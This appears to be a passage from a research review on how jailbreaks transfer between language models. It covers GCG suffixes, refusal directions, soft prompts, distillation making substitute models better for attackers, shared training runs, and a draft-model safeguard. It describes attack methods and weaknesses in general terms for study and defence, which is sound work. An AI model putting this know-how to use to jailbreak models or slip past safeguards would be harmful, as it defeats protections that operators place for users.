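Two interventions by Ball and colleagues gave modest support for a causal link. In the first, they used Vicuna to reword each request ten times and found that versions that activated refusal more strongly tended to be harder to jailbreak. The correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2, so this explained at most about 3% of the variation. In the second, they changed the suffix search to favour a larger push. The success rate on Llama-3.2 rose from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best of six settings, but fell to about 1% at two others. Favouring a sideways shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65% in a much smaller test (from 29 successes to 53).

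*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) also reports that the position of activations along the refusal direction correlated with the attack success rate, at 0.98 on Llama-2-7B and 0.95 on Llama-2-13B. The p-values imply that each correlation comes from only five data points.

### Similar models and a test by distillation

Angell and colleagues looked for the cause of transfer between models in how similarly the models represent ordinary text. They took 10,000 harmless instructions and found, for each model, the 100 instructions whose activations were closest to those of each instruction. If G₁ and G₂ are the sets of neighbouring pairs for two models, the similarity of the models is

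|G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|,

which is 1 if the models agree on every neighbour and 0 if they agree on none. The measure uses only harmless text, which keeps it largely separate from the models' refusal behaviour.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. The prediction was never weak for highly similar pairs, but it was also strong for some dissimilar pairs. This correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these, and three were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Similar models also tend to share a developer and training data, so we can't tell the cause from the correlation alone.

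Angell and colleagues therefore made some models more similar by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's answers. They trained three students on the answers that teachers from other model families gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included the students' own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve their safety training, but no teacher's answers to such requests. Similarity rose by between 0.10 and 0.14, for example from 0.28 to 0.42 when Qwen2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B.

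After distillation, jailbreaks that were strong on the student succeeded more often on the teacher, in all three pairs. Results on the student had become a better predictor of which prompts would work on the teacher, but the prompts were no more effective than before, because the teacher and the list of jailbreaks were unchanged. Angell and colleagues also made new suffixes using the students before and after distillation, and those made afterwards worked better on the teachers. This is stronger evidence that similarity helps attackers, because the prompts themselves had improved.

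The experiment still can't show whether transfer comes from shared representations or from shared habits of continuation, because a student that imitates a teacher's answers can acquire both. The similarity of their representations also rose early in training and then levelled off, while transfer changed somewhat differently. Angell and colleagues suggest that the two differed because similarity was measured at only one layer.

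### Attacks on text and attacks on activations

Two models can represent the same texts as similar yet store that information differently. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, 2025) argue that this difference explains why text jailbreaks can transfer between models while other attacks usually do not. They wanted to explain why two earlier studies had found almost no transfer of image jailbreaks between models that take both images and text as input.

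Their theory starts with a model that computes

f(x) = w·φ(x),

where φ(x) is the list of activations for input x, and w converts them into an output. A second model rotates the activations with a matrix Q and adjusts its weights to compensate, so that φ′(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w′ = Qᵀw. The two models give the same output for every input.

An attacker who changes the input therefore does equal damage to both. An attacker who adds δ directly to the activations changes the first model's output by w·δ but the second's by w·(Qδ). If Q is a random rotation, the best such attack on the first model is as likely to push the second model's output the wrong way as the right way. With H activations, the average size of its effect on the second model, as a share of its effect on the first, is about

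√(2/(πH)).

For H = 4,096, that is 1.2%. These two models would be identical by Angell and colleagues' measure, because a rotation doesn't change which texts are neighbours. Two models can therefore be highly similar by that measure even if attacks on activations barely transfer between them.

The theory assumes that the two models compute exactly the same function, which real models don't. It shows that attacks on text can transfer, but gives no reason to expect that they usually will.

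Gupta and colleagues tested the theory with soft prompts, lists of learned numbers that an attacker feeds into a model in place of tokens. These rarely worked on independently developed models, but they did transfer among 13 closely related versions of one small Llama 3 model. The average cosine similarity between activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was above 0.9 for these versions and below 0.05 for independent models. The soft-prompt attacks varied a lot from run to run. For text attacks on ordinary language models, Gupta and colleagues relied on earlier results from Zou and colleagues.

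In one experiment, text suffixes made on pairs of models that can read images had success rates from 0% to 100% on 14 other models. Success seemed higher when the models shared an underlying language model. Some successful suffixes produced harmful answers without anything like the agreeable opening the search had aimed for. This is evidence against the simplest explanation based on habits of continuation, in which a suffix forces the first few words of the answer and the model continues from there.

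Images behave more like soft prompts in these models because a separate component, which differs between models, converts each image into activations for the language model. When Gupta and colleagues optimised an attack on the converted image, using only the language model, the attack did transfer.

### The same data and different training runs

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether training on the same data gives models the same weaknesses. They used 75 models with a billion parameters each, three for each of 25 sets of pretraining data. The three models in each group differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, for a total of 150 models.

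They then collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often each prompt avoided a refusal. The table shows how closely these rates matched between models, after correcting for sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

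Models with the same pretraining data agreed only 0.032 more than models with different data, which suggests that shared data was not the main cause of transfer. Sharing a pretraining run added 0.173 to agreement. Even repeating a run with the same seed on different hardware produced a model that matched the original little better than one trained with a new seed. The pretraining data had more effect on how often a model broke overall, accounting for an estimated 49% of the variation (95% interval 12% to 70%).

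Shared data and training may still explain why even unrelated models agreed so much. Different data sets can contain much of the same text, and all 150 models had the same design and safety training. Some of the agreement also comes from the prompts, because most models refuse the plainest requests and fail against the strongest templates.

Chang and colleagues used prompts from public collections and did not optimise any of them against these models, so the experiment doesn't test overfitting directly. It does show that each training run has its own weaknesses, which a search such as GCG could exploit.

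The result probably doesn't come from errors by the automatic judge. When two people labelled 1,200 answers from four of the models, models from the same run still agreed more. But these labels record only whether a model refused, not whether its answer was harmful.

### Targets that still recognise the harm

A suffix that overfits may fail because the target model still detects what the user is asking for. Lin, Li and colleagues tested this in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) by having models complete a sentence about a prompt's intent. They removed one part of the prompt at a time and measured how much the model's prediction changed.

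In their example of a request about building a bomb, a GCG suffix accounted for 63% of the total influence on the source model, Llama-2-7B, but 35% on the target, Llama-2-13B. They conclude that the suffix draws the source model's attention away from the harmful words, whereas the target's attention shifts back to them and it refuses.

Their figures support only part of this explanation. Without the suffix, the two most harmful words together had 58% of the influence on each model. With the suffix, their share was 15% on the source model and 26% on the target. But on the target, each of these words had about as much influence as "how" or "to", so they did not stand out. The shares also add up to 100%, so adding any influential text lowers the share of every other word.

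Lin and colleagues swapped the two halves of the suffix, which cut its influence on the source model from 63% to 40%, and they took this drop as evidence of overfitting. It shows that the suffix's influence depends on the order of its tokens, but not that it depends on one model's weights. If overfitted suffixes are also the most fragile, the ones that transfer would be less fragile, and SmoothLLM's certificate would be less likely to cover them.

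This account is compatible with Ball and colleagues' results, since the suffixes that fail to hide a prompt's harmfulness from a target model may be the same ones that shift the model's activations too little. Testing this would require taking both measurements on the same suffixes.

### Using several models, and inherited weaknesses

Training runs have different weaknesses, but switching between models would probably make attacks only slightly harder. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another. They worked 93.1% as often when the second model came from a different run on the same data, and 91.9% as often when the data differed too. The best single attack template stayed the best in only 27% of pairs that shared data but not a run, but this would make little difference to an attacker with several good templates.

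Using several models would help more if the same prompt had to get past all of them, for instance if the operator returned an answer only when no model refused. The system would then also refuse any harmless request that even one model refused.

Models from the same pretraining run that differed only in the order of their safety training examples had nearly identical weaknesses, and their best template was the same in 67% of pairs. Other fine-tuned versions of a model may also inherit its weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a pretrained model's activations predict with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak will transfer to a model fine-tuned from it. A company that fine-tunes a public model should therefore assume that attackers can use the public version to prepare prompts.

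Distilled models could inherit weaknesses in the same way, but Angell and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish this, because they measured whether jailbreaks that worked on the student also worked on the teacher. To show inheritance, researchers would need to test whether the teacher's jailbreaks work better on the student after distillation.

The experiment shows that keeping weights secret offers limited protection, because a model's ordinary answers are enough to build a better substitute for it. Angell and colleagues therefore favour safeguards outside the model, such as Constitutional Classifiers.

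### Detecting attacks with a small draft model

Defenders can also use transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first sends each prompt to a very small model, which writes 20 draft answers. Llama Guard 2 then checks each draft together with the prompt. If it labels at least four drafts unsafe (more than 15%), the system refuses the request. Otherwise, the main model answers. Users never see the drafts, so the quality of the drafts doesn't matter.

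This can work even if a jailbreak transfers only some of the time, because the small model almost never writes an unsafe answer to an ordinary prompt. Cai and colleagues argue that any unsafe draft is therefore a strong warning sign, but the threshold they tested requires at least four unsafe drafts out of 20. If each draft independently has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one in 20 is 88%, but the chance of at least four is only 13%. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms.

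The safeguard worked much better against GCG than against AutoDAN. With drafts from OPT-125M, it missed 57% fewer GCG attacks than Llama Guard 2 did when checking the prompt alone, but only 7.7% fewer AutoDAN attacks. AutoDAN's prompts also transferred to small models less often, usually less than 20% of the time, while GCG's transfer rate reached 88% for some pairs.

Compared with checking the main model's finished answer, the safeguard missed 17.4% fewer attacks on average, but this result was less consistent, with a standard deviation of 44.7% across set-ups. It stopped attacks much faster, in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, because the main model never had to answer them. Most prompts on a real service are harmless, though, and the main model still has to answer them. Cai and colleagues report a 0.59% increase in response time for these prompts.

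The safeguard accepted 98% of harmless prompts, the same share as Llama Guard 2 alone, though few of these prompts sounded dangerous.

Cai and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks but report no test of one. They argue that the draft and main models' different vocabularies make it hard to write a prompt that jailbreaks the main model without triggering an unsafe draft. However, an attack may also fail on the small draft model because it can't follow the instructions. Encoded requests transferred badly even between much larger models, and a model with 125 million parameters may output nonsense. The safeguard is therefore likely to be weakest against attacks that only a more capable model can follow.

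### From small open models to frontier systems

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than today's leading systems. Chang and colleagues used models with at most a billion parameters. Ball and colleagues studied only GCG suffixes, on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues included 70-billion-parameter models, but their distilled student models all had 14 billion or fewer. Researchers need a model's activations to measure its refusal direction, so outsiders can't repeat these tests on closed models.

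Adversarial prompts may transfer more as models grow. Angell and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both cite the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that large models are converging on similar representations of the world. In Chang and colleagues' tests on one data set, sharing a pretraining run added 0.171 to the correlation for billion-parameter models, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 for the two smaller sizes. The smaller increase for the largest models is slight evidence of convergence, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

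Even if transfer increases with model size, detectors and training on known attacks may still stop a prompt on a frontier system. Closely related models probably share weaknesses at any size, since this held for fine-tuned versions, separate training runs and distilled students. The magnitudes of the effects are much less likely to carry over to models of other sizes.
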